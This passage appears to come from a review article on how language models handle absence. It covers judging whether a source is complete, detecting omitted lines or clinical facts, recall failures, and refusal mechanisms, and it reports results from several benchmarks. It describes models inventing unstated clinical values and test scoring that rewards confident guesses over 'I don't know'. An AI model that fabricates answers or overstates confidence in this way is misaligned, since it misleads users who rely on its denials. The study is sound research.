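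Using one value of m for every question would also be wrong. Suppose a model denies the existence of 2 percent of well-known trials and 60 percent of obscure ones, and nine in ten questions are about well-known ones. Its average m is then just under 8 percent. But for a small trial in a regional journal, m is 60 percent, so at even prior odds there is still a 37.5 percent chance that the trial exists after the model denies it. Using the average would give about 7 percent. Measuring m and a for an actual model requires testing it on both real and invented items.

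### Judging whether a source is complete

When a document or list is in the context window, recall matters less, but someone still has to judge what the source covers, and users often leave that to the model. Min and colleagues built the CROWN-QA data set, which includes the drug-label test, to measure how well models make this judgement.

Under their criterion, the right answer is "no" if the evidence is complete for whatever it covers and covers everything the question asks about. Otherwise, the right answer is "unknown". In their example, a model must say whether any 2024 paper, in any track of an invented conference called MLConf, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The model sees a list of titles without that phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it shows the top twenty results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown".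 The answer is also "unknown" if the list is the complete index of the main track, because the paper could have been in another track.

Most of the data set consists of 2,500 pairs of invented cases, on subjects such as student records, grant rules and lists of contraindications. Both cases in a pair have the same question and observed facts, and the thing asked about appears in neither. Only the description of the source differs, so that "no" is right in one case and "unknown" in the other. A model that always answers "no", or always "unknown", gets exactly half of the cases right but never both cases in a pair.

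Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models. They use *over-closure* for answering "no" when the evidence leaves the question open, and *under-closure* for answering "unknown" when the evidence justifies a "no". With a plain prompt that didn't explain the criterion, over-closure was more common than under-closure in all three models. They also tried prompts that stated the criterion, alone or with a further instruction. Each cell gives the rate of over-closure and then the rate of under-closure, in percent.

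| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Criterion stated | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Criterion, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Criterion, and "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Criterion, then a second look at the answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |

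Min and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly trades one kind of error for the other. The last two rows support this. A second look made Qwen far more hesitant and Gemma more prone to say "no". But the conclusion slightly understates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, which left Qwen and Haiku with fewer errors of both kinds than the plain prompt did.

No prompt helped much with one kind of case, though the averages don't show this. In some pairs, the text doesn't state whether a list is complete, and the model has to infer it from the name of the source. For example, one text lists three paper titles from the conference's "master index", and the other lists the same three from its "highlights digest". Under the plain prompt, the stated criterion, step-by-step reasoning and a form with a question about coverage, the models were right in 82 to 100 percent of cases for sources like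 the master index, but in 0 to 28 percent for sources like the digest. In three of those four conditions, Gemma treated every digest, bulletin and summary as complete.

Hardly anyone would mistake a highlights digest for a full list, though it's debatable whether a "master index" has to be complete. The models did better when a source was complete but covered too narrow a range. With the plain prompt, Haiku answered "no" to both halves in 68 percent of the pairs that set a complete source against a partial one, but in only 13 percent of the pairs in which the other source was complete for something else, such as the main track. These models seem to notice more easily that a list covers the wrong thing than that it is incomplete.

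The form that asked about coverage had the model write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered and whether the evidence was sufficient. Among the wrong answers, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence, in 45 percent of cases for Haiku and 72 percent for Gemma. This suggests where the errors arise, but the models' written answers may not reflect how they reached the verdict. On texts that prominently mention a complete record but display something else, adding step-by-step reasoning to this form lowered Haiku's accuracy by 37 percentage points and Qwen's by 30, but raised Gemma's by 20.

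Min and colleagues repeated the test on real conference proceedings in language technology, using lists of paper titles from two collections. The right answer was "no" if the model was given both lists in full, and "unknown" if it was given only one of them or a selection from both. With the plain prompt, Gemma answered "no" almost regardless of what it was given. Qwen now erred in the other direction, answering "no" in only 35 percent of the cases where that was justified. Stating the criterion made Qwen answer "unknown" every time, even with both lists complete, and made Haiku answer "no" to 97 percent of the partial selections. So the direction of a model's errors on invented records doesn't reliably predict the direction of its errors on real ones. But all three models did at least as badly on partial selections as on single complete lists, whatever the prompt.

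### When the prompt states what is complete

In CROWN-QA, the model has to work out whether a source is complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tells the model in the prompt whether the source is complete, so the model only has to apply the rule.

The paper presents each of its 320 short scenarios under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world assumptions. In one scenario, a software service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. Service F has passed its unit tests, but the record doesn't mention approval. The question is whether Service F may go into production. Under the open-world assumption the answer is "unknown", and under the closed-world assumption it is "false". Under the local closed-world assumption, the prompt lists the kinds of fact for which the record is complete. Here the list includes permission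 to go into production, so the answer is again "false".

In 128 of the scenarios, the record is enough to determine the answer, so it stays the same under all three assumptions. In the other 192 it changes. Belardinelli and colleagues counted a scenario as correct only if a model got all three versions right. This matters because a program that always treats missing facts the same way can answer 70 percent of all the questions correctly without getting all three versions right in any of those 192 scenarios. All figures in the table are percentages averaged over three runs.

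| Model | All questions | Scenarios whose answer changes | Local version, fact listed as complete (correct: "false") | Local version, fact not listed (correct: "unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100 |
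| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 |

Llama 4 Scout scored barely higher overall than the program that ignores the rule. Three of the models with good overall scores never closed a question that should have stayed open, but they missed about half of the questions that the prompt declared closed, often by answering "unknown". Maverick's near-perfect score shows that the questions are clear enough to answer. Newer models don't necessarily have this skill, since Maverick dates from 2025 and the DeepSeek models from 2026.

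The same mistake would affect an *agent*, a model that takes actions. In another version of the test, the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When a complete record justified a denial, five of the six models asked for more information in 21 to 46 percent of cases, while the sixth, Maverick, never did. Such an agent would keep asking people about an approval when the complete register already shows there is none, which is annoying but usually less harmful than a wrong denial.

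Some errors went the other way. When the evidence came from one complete and one partial source, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a fact missing from the partial source as false in about 30 percent of the cases where it should have left the question open. Models also made errors when they were given new information about completeness during a conversation. Belardinelli and colleagues first told the models that nothing was complete, then that everything was, and finally that only a shorter list of things was. The models almost always switched correctly from "unknown" to "false" at the second step. But in the dialogues where the shorter list still covered the question, Llama 4 Scout wrongly went back to "unknown" 97 percent of the time, Mistral Small 79 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 4 percent.

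### Too much "no" and too much "unknown"

Models mostly erred by answering "no" too readily in CROWN-QA and "unknown" too readily in ClosureBench. The most likely explanation is that the tasks are difficult at different steps. A model that has to infer whether a list is complete tends to assume that it is, while a model that is told that completeness holds for one kind of fact often answers "unknown" even when "no" follows.

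Some results within each study support this. With the criterion in the prompt, Haiku got both halves of a CROWN-QA pair right 98 percent of the time when the text stated whether the list was complete, but only 11 percent of the time when the text implied it. So Haiku could apply the criterion but usually couldn't infer whether a list was complete. In ClosureBench, the models were right on 87 to 100 percent of questions when the prompt declared nothing complete, so they could leave a question open. Most did worst when they had to answer "no" for some kinds of missing fact and leave other kinds open.

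The explanation is tentative because the studies had no models in common and offered different answer choices. CROWN-QA allowed only "certified negative" and "unknown", and a model choosing between two unfamiliar labels may behave differently from one writing a normal reply. Neither study included the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of the CROWN-QA cases and all of the ClosureBench cases came from templates, and the ClosureBench agents chose actions but did not carry them out.

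Using these error rates as m in the odds rule would also be a mistake. They measure over-closure, which is answering "no" without sufficient grounds, and that answer may still be true. If a model sees twenty search results and answers that no MLConf paper had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, that is an error under CROWN-QA even if there was no such paper. The rate m includes only denials of things that exist, and it depends on how many relevant items the source leaves out as well as on how the model handles those omissions.

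When someone pastes in a list and wants to know what isn't on it, it is safest to say what the list covers, if they know. If they write "These are all the trials in the national register up to June" rather than "here are some trials", the model doesn't have to guess whether the list is complete. The model may still answer "unknown" when it could have said "no", but the user can usually spot that error by looking at the list. A "no" based on a digest of highlights is harder to catch, because nothing in the answer shows that the list had gaps.

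## Can a model tell what is missing from a text?

Even if a source is complete, a model's "no" is justified only if the model hasn't overlooked the thing in question. For example, a model that misses the description of a trial in children on page four of a leaflet may wrongly say that the leaflet does not mention children.

To support the claim that a leaflet doesn't mention a particular thing, a model only has to look for that thing. If it claims that nothing is missing from the leaflet, it has to work out everything the leaflet should contain and then look for all of it. Models are much worse at this second task, even when they have the full original to compare the leaflet with.

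### Deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, June 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. Original and copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens. A short conventional program could find every deleted line.

The answers were scored with F1, which combines *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of the model's listed lines that really are missing, and recall is the share of the missing lines that the model lists.

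F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten lines are missing from a 100-line poem and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 75 percent, its recall is 60 percent and its F1 is about 67 percent. A model that copies out the whole original poem has perfect recall but a precision of only 10 percent, so its F1 is about 18 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, had the best average, 71.2 percent. It scored 95.4 percent on numbers and 87.3 percent on poems, but only 30.9 percent on code changes, where no model got above 40 percent. Mixtral-8x7B scored 4.9 percent on poems, less than it would have got by copying them out. Yet it scored perfectly at similar lengths on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find an out-of-place sentence in a long text. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 40.2 percent here but applied ClosureBench's rules about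 complete records almost perfectly, which suggests that a model can reason well from an absence without being good at noticing one.

Fu and colleagues also inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the texts and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored about 99 percent on poems and at least 86 percent on code changes. With deletions, the same models had scored 30 to 74 percent on poems and 29 to 36 percent on code changes. The comparison may exaggerate how much harder deletions are to detect, because a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a poem or a piece of code, whereas the lines around a deletion may still read normally.

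All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how a model released in late 2026 would do. Fu and colleagues deleted whole lines and supplied the original, and they warn that solving their test would not show that a model can spot a missing argument or piece of evidence. Studies from August 2026 tested newer models on harder omissions and found a similar weakness.

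### The attention-gap hypothesis

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in *attention*, the mechanism by which most language models draw on earlier text. The model computes a set of numbers, called a *key*, for each token. To process a later token, it computes another set, called a *query*, compares it with the earlier keys, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy, so it has no keys for a query to match.

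To test this idea, they marked each gap, either with ten underscores or with the words "missing line". These are the average F1 scores, in percent:

| Model | Gaps unmarked | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |

The gains are large and fit the hypothesis. But the marks also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would make the task easier for any reader, whatever mechanism it used. GPT-4.1-mini still missed or misreported many lines even with the gaps marked, so the lack of a key can't be its only difficulty. The experiment also didn't examine the models' attention directly.

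Even if the hypothesis is right, a model that uses attention can still detect gaps, because each deleted line is still in the original. The model can look for each line of the original in the copy, and any line without a match is missing. Reasoning modes give a model room to do this one line at a time, and the models often wrote several times as much text as the document contained. But reasoning improved the averages only modestly, from 63.6 to 71.2 percent for Gemini and from 66.9 to 69.6 percent for Claude.

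Another possible explanation is that the request itself is difficult. "Is anything missing?" doesn't name anything to search for, so a person or a model has to think of the candidates. If that is the main problem, a model should do better when given a list of things to check, even if its attention mechanism stays the same.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

AI scribes turn a consultation between doctor and patient into a draft note for the patient's record. Because there are too many notes for people to check, companies often use an *LLM judge*, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. The judge has no complete note for comparison, so it has to work out from the conversation what the note should contain.

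Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested LLM judges on 500 pairs of notes. The notes in each pair were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact from the conversation, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the other, counting ties as half, so random guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

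Results were worse when the judge saw only one note and had no matching note to compare it with, as would be the case in practice. The best version that gave scores flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The best version that answered yes or no flagged 42.3 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1 percent of the complete ones.

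Fox and colleagues tried telling the judge to check for completeness, asking it eight times, rewording the prompt and letting a program search for better prompts. With settings that gave the judge no room to reason, these changes mostly made it flag more notes of both kinds or fewer of both.

It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways. The first used separate model calls. One extracted the facts without seeing the note, another removed unsupported facts and graded the rest by importance, and others checked whether each fact was in the note. The software flagged the note if any fact graded critical was missing. The second was a single prompt, written by the optimising program, that told the model to list the facts and then check them. This prompt worked only when the model had room to write out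 its reasoning.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge, one open question | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single list-then-check prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

This is a real improvement, but even the better method missed almost two thirds of the notes with an omission. The more expensive method cost about 45 cents a note, compared with 5 cents for the single prompt. It raised fewer false alarms and named the missing fact, while the single prompt returned only a score.

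Both methods almost never flagged a note that had stated a fact twice when only the main statement was gone. The separate steps flagged none of 57 such notes and the single prompt flagged four. It's debatable whether these count as failures, since the fact is still in the note. Fox and colleagues point out that the surviving mention was usually under a different heading, where a doctor in a hurry might not look.

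The methods also behaved differently on 261 notes from real products. With the same thresholds, the single prompt flagged 85.1 percent of the notes where an earlier audit had confirmed an omission, but also 44.2 percent of those where the audit had confirmed no error. Real notes leave out many things, while the artificial ones lacked only a single planted fact. After Fox and colleagues reset the threshold, the figures fell to 32.2 and 5.2 percent.

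Fox works for Composo, which evaluates AI systems and so has an interest in showing that ordinary judges fall short. However, one of the judges that did badly came from the team's own production service. Only one doctor, who is also one of the paper's authors, reviewed notes on which the separate steps and an ordinary judge disagreed. No outside clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions would count as faults in a real note.

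### Is attention the problem, or the request?

Fox and colleagues adopt the attention-gap explanation, but their own results suggest that the request matters a great deal. When they gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for a single overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. When they asked for a separate verdict on each fact, it rose to 0.786. The judge model and its attention mechanism were the same throughout, so the model could detect many absences once it was asked about each fact.

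Extra reasoning helped less, raising the ordinary judge's score from 0.570 to 0.670, still well below the fact-by-fact checks. It seemed to help at least as much with added and altered content as with omissions, so it didn't close the gap between them. A judge from the Gemini family also did far better on additions than on omissions.

A study cited by Fox and colleagues suggests that models have a particular difficulty with noticing omissions. Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. If open requests were as hard for people as for models, the doctors should have missed more omissions. But they reviewed different texts under different conditions, and nobody has given doctors and models the same notes. For now, the attention hypothesis is plausible as a partial explanation, and the case for naming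 what to look for is much stronger.

### When nobody has the full list

In both of these tests, a document in the context window contained whatever was missing. A model often has to judge completeness without such a document, for instance when it reviews a list of accepted answers for an exam. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why omissions are particularly hard to find in this situation. A reviewer that could judge perfectly whether any given answer belongs on the list could find every wrong entry by checking the entries one by one. But to find a missing answer, it would first have to think of that answer, which whoever wrote the list failed to do. If the reviewer knew how many answers there should be, it could tell that some were missing, but not which ones.

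To test whether models can tell what is missing from a text, researchers used lists of synonyms from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. They planted two wrong words in some lists, removed two correct words from others and asked models to repair them. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86 percent of the planted words but restored only 15 percent of the missing ones. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B restored 37.5 percent, but it also added an average of more than five unsupported words to each list that needed no repair. A few of those additions may have been right, because WordNet lacks some synonyms.

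Chen and colleagues then removed that doubt with a mechanical task. A reviewer was given fifteen words, a rule such as "contains a double letter" and a draft list of the words that satisfy it. GPT-5.1 caught 94 percent of the planted errors and 64 percent of the omissions, but it also added something to 54 percent of the lists that were already correct. After subtracting such false alarms, Chen and colleagues could not distinguish its success with omissions from zero, while its success with planted errors remained clear. The subtraction may be too harsh, because restoring the exact missing word is harder than adding any word.

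The same task gives further evidence that models need to go through candidates one at a time. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 93 percent when it judged each word separately but only 67 percent when it had to list all the matching words at once. With reasoning, it scored about 98 percent both ways. Checking candidates one at a time works here because the model has all fifteen words. It can't help the model find a synonym or side effect that it doesn't think of.

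### Why "is X there?" is easier

Unlike an open question about what is missing, a question that names an item gives the model something specific to look for. If a user asks whether a leaflet mentions kidney disease, the model can search for those words and for related ones such as "renal impairment", without working out what else the leaflet should contain. The search can still fail if the text uses an unexpected term or spreads the information over several passages.

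Small errors also add up when a model answers the open question. In one set of complete notes, Fox and colleagues' checks gave credit, on average, for 95.3 percent of the facts on the list. Some of the remaining facts may really have been absent, so the checks falsely reported at most about 5 percent of facts as missing. That error rate would be tolerable for a user who asks about one fact, but if a model checks 38 facts, each with an independent 5 percent chance of error, it will report at least one false gap in 86 percent of complete notes. Even at 1 percent per check, it would do so in 32 percent. Fox and colleagues' simplest method, which checked about 62 facts and flagged a note if any wasn't fully covered, flagged 98.7 percent of the complete notes. The method with separate steps kept its false alarms low by responding only to critical facts.

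When asked whether a text mentions a specific item, models sometimes miss it and sometimes report it when it is absent. In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested four models on 385 artificial conversations between doctors and patients, based on real hospital records. They asked 600 questions about whether the doctor had linked a certain finding to a certain diagnosis. Half of the conversations contained a sentence that stated the link. With the whole conversation in the context window, the models were right 87 to 94 percent of the time. Their errors included both false "not mentioned" answers and reports of links that the conversation didn't state.

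Another 1,500 questions asked for a test result or a medication that never appeared in the conversation, so the right answer was "insufficient information". With the whole conversation available, Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied an answer in 9 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25 percent, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in 30 percent each. Many of these answers were invented rather than taken from the wrong visit. The rates are somewhat too high because the scoring program counted some long-winded refusals as answers.

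### Longer and shorter versions of the text

More of the record does not always help. When Wang and colleagues gave the models only the latest visit, the models supplied fewer unstated facts than when they had the whole conversation. The table shows how often the models answered when they should have said that the information was insufficient.

| What the model received | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
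|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest visit only | 12% | 10% | 1% | 7% |
| Whole conversation | 30% | 30% | 9% | 25% |
| Short summary | 20% | 22% | 6% | 26% |
| Table of events by visit | 44% | 34% | 52% | 56% |

With more generous scoring, the average difference between the latest visit and the whole conversation shrank from 16 percentage points to 9. A short extract still isn't the better choice, because a model that sees only the latest visit can't answer most questions about earlier ones. "Insufficient information" is then the right reply so often that the model may simply give that reply more readily. On questions about test results that the conversation did state, the models were right only 12 to 16 percent of the time with the latest visit, against 78 to 84 percent with the whole conversation.

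The table of events is the most surprising case, with the best score on stated test results, about 90 percent, and the worst on unstated facts. Perhaps a neat table of values makes a model more likely to produce another value, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

Condensing a text can also produce false "not mentioned" answers. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues put the sentence linking a finding to a diagnosis into a conversation, then had software condense the conversation. They tested a summary of about 500 tokens and two *memory systems*, programs that store short facts or notes for a model to read later. On the 19 questions where the right answer was "yes", no model got more than one right from any of the condensed versions. These versions usually kept the test result but left out the doctor's statement about what it meant. Nineteen questions are too few for a precise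 rate, but the pattern was the same for all four models.

Searching the record instead of condensing it preserves the original wording, but the relevant part may never reach the model. Wang and colleagues' software picked the five visits it judged most relevant to a question, and these included the right one 92.6 percent of the time. In the other cases, a model could not have found the answer, however well it read the five visits.

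A more radical form of compression has the opposite risk, that the model may draw on a document when a question is about something else. To save computation, software can store the keys and values that attention computes for a long document. The *values* are the information a model takes from each token. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) studies *cartridges*, which replace this store with a much smaller one, trained on questions and answers about the document. Because the training includes only questions about the document, it doesn't teach the model when to ignore it.

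Laguna and colleagues found that cartridges interfere with unrelated questions more than the full document does. For example, a model asked about Saturn may bring in an unrelated stored document. To count the clearest cases, they used a second model to flag answers that invented a quotation from the document or wrongly cited it as their source. A correct answer could still count as contaminated. For someone checking whether a text mentions something, an invented quotation is worse than a vague "yes" because it looks like proof.

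They propose either adding some unrelated questions to the training or using a *router*, a program that removes the cartridge when a question seems irrelevant to the document. Both reduced the interference in their tests. But "Does this report mention Saturn?" is a question about the report even if it never mentions Saturn. A router that looked only at the topic might remove the cartridge the model needs to give a well-founded "no".

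## Does "I know of no such thing" mean the model never learned of it?

When a user asks about a drug without supplying a document or allowing a search, the model has only its weights to go on. Suppose it answers, "I know of no trial of this drug in children." The user may conclude that the model never learned of one, but that runs together three claims:

- The model can't recall a trial in response to this question.
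- Its weights contain nothing about a trial.
- Its training data contained nothing about a trial.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. A model can have a fact in its weights and fail to recall it. A paper can have been in the training data without leaving a usable trace, because the model processed it once and then trained on billions of other words. A later claim can also be true while an earlier one is false, because a model can sometimes work out or complete something that its training data never stated.

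### Facts a model has but can't recall

A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at a club called the Boardwalk, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers call this the *reversal curse*. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to show that a wrong answer can mean either that the model lacks the fact or that it can't recall it. They built a test called WikiProfile to tell the two apart and ran it on 13 models.

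The test has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things, such as a band and a club. A direct question asks for the one that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. Each model answered every question eight times, and its grade on a question was

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A grade above 0.5 counted as success. Calderon and colleagues then used two definitions:

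- A fact is *encoded* if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks that show it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words. One task is to continue the text, and the other is to answer a question about what comes next.
- A fact is *known* if the model succeeds on all four of a set of questions without that text. Two are direct and two are reverse, in different wordings.

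They measured encoding with reasoning switched off, so that a model couldn't pass by working out the answer from other facts.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and with reasoning they failed on 11 to 12 percent. Making a model bigger helped more with encoding than with recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model left 85 percent of the facts unencoded and the largest left 23 percent, but as the models got bigger, a larger share of their errors concerned facts they had encoded.

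Obscure facts suffered most. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, in percent:

| | Facts from the least-visited fifth of pages | Facts from the most-visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5 | 99.5 |
| Recalled without reasoning, among those encoded | 63.3 | 84.6 |

Here the model had stored nearly all the facts about obscure subjects but often couldn't produce them, though the usual explanation for a model's errors on such subjects is that it never stored the facts.

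GPT-5 also recalled fewer of its encoded facts when the question was reversed (74 percent) than when it was direct (82.9 percent). But in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. So the models could often recognize an answer that they couldn't produce. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

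If the paper on the Hungarian trial names the hospital before the drug, then "Which hospital tested this drug on children?" is a reverse question. A model might list the drug when asked about the hospital's trials but fail to name the hospital when asked about the drug.

Reasoning helped models built for it recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly know, and at most 20 percent of those they hadn't encoded. It also cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine percentage points to two. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find a stored answer, because these facts take only one step and there is little to deduce. They concede that deduction could also partly explain the pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. A model's denial is therefore weaker evidence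 when the model answers without reasoning.

### How far these results apply to denials

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in one of two attempts with helpful text, but as known only if it succeeds in all four attempts without that text. A model that names the right club both times but the right band only once therefore counts as not knowing the fact. The comparison between obscure and popular facts is safer, because the same definitions apply to both groups.

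The facts were also likely to be in the training data, since developers tend to favour Wikipedia as a source. Calderon and colleagues kept only facts with a single clear answer. A model may never have learned of a trial published in a regional journal, so we can't assume that it has encoded 95 percent of such trials.

WikiProfile scores wrong answers but leaves out replies in which the model doesn't attempt an answer. Such replies were rare because the prompts asked for only a short answer. The study shows that models can fail to recall facts they have stored, but it doesn't show how often a model that fails this way writes "I know of no such band" instead of naming the wrong one.

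It also shows why it is so hard to establish that the weights contain nothing about a subject. One success proves that a fact is encoded, but the fact may still be encoded after two failures, because another prompt might have worked. Calderon and colleagues allow for this when a model fails both encoding tasks and then gets the questions right with reasoning. The model may have inferred the answer, or the tasks may have missed a stored fact. A claim that something is missing from the weights is therefore also an absence claim, about a source that nobody can search completely.

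Researchers who study the inside of models use the term *hidden knowledge* for facts that a model has encoded but doesn't express in its answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may express some of these facts when given a different context. If they are right, one denial is weak evidence that the model never learned of something.

### What makes a model refuse

A model that can't recall a fact may invent one or decline to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found part of the mechanism that determines which it does. They asked Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They excluded the rest.

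They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks the activity inside a model into many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four subjects, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The known feature responded to Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown feature to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown feature was also more often active on titles of songs released after the models' cutoff.

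To test whether these features affect the answers, Ferrando and colleagues altered them while the model was running. When they raised the unknown feature in the smallest chat model, it refused to answer almost every question in a set about unknown names, and it also refused to answer about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the feature's influence from the weights, refusals became much rarer. Raising the known feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B reacted similarly but less strongly.

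The unknown feature seems to disrupt recall as well as trigger a refusal. Later parts of the model normally collect facts from the last token of a name and carry them to the point where the answer begins. Raising the unknown feature weakened those parts' attention to the name, which disrupted this process.

So a model can refuse to answer about someone whose details are in its weights. The researchers forced this to happen, and the experiment doesn't show how often it happens by itself. But the "Michael Joordan" example suggests it could happen in ordinary use, if a typing error makes a famous name register as unknown. The features also respond to names, not to the particular fact being asked about. A model may recognise the name of a common drug but have learned nothing about trials in children. Recognising the name would then make it more likely to answer, even with no basis for an answer.

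The reason a model gives for refusing may also be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, including some that cite a lack of access to real-time information. Changing a feature inside the model didn't change what information it could access, so lack of access would be the wrong explanation for such a refusal.

### A flat "no" counts as an answer

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why models often answer even when something inside them indicates that they shouldn't. They examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions concerned things nobody knows, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

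Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. Nguyen and colleagues compared the best score for a token that begins an answer with the best score for one that begins an abstention, such as "unsure":

margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

If the margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In 97.6 percent of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote.

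When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81 percent of the time, on average. This measure is called the *AUC* (area under the curve), where 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. The models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

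Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small share of each model's parts, typically about 5 percent. The parts that favour answering act in earlier layers, and the parts that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. The researchers trained a small separate program on the activity of these parts. It was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own margin at deciding when to answer, and it reduced false abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The models therefore had better information about whether they could answer than their behaviour showed, and some of their "I don't know" replies were mistakes.

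Under these definitions, "Don't know" counts as an abstention, but "No" counts as an answer, like "Yes" and "Exactly". So "No, there are no studies" could come from the same early push to answer that produces an imaginary trial. This is a conjecture, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't test denials of existence separately. Still, a flat "no" shouldn't be treated as a more confident version of "I don't know", since the two may be produced in different ways.

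### How test scores distort the choice

Training also affects which of these replies a model favours, because developers may tune models for tests that reward a guess over "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might score an honest "I don't know" lower than a passable answer containing made-up details.

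Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t, the confidence target. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Suppose a model's information makes it 70 percent likely that nobody has tested a drug on children. A flat "no" then has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9, or −2, so the model should abstain.

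By contrast, a model tuned for the usual tests may produce the same "no" whether the evidence makes that answer 60 or 99 percent likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the problem, because the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. They describe incentives but don't measure how strongly any developer's training follows them. Some training discourages guessing. Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's report on Gemma 2, which describes adding examples that encourage refusals because those examples improved factual accuracy. So a cautious phrase can also come from training, and it may not reflect what the model has encoded in a particular case.

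### When the thing really doesn't exist

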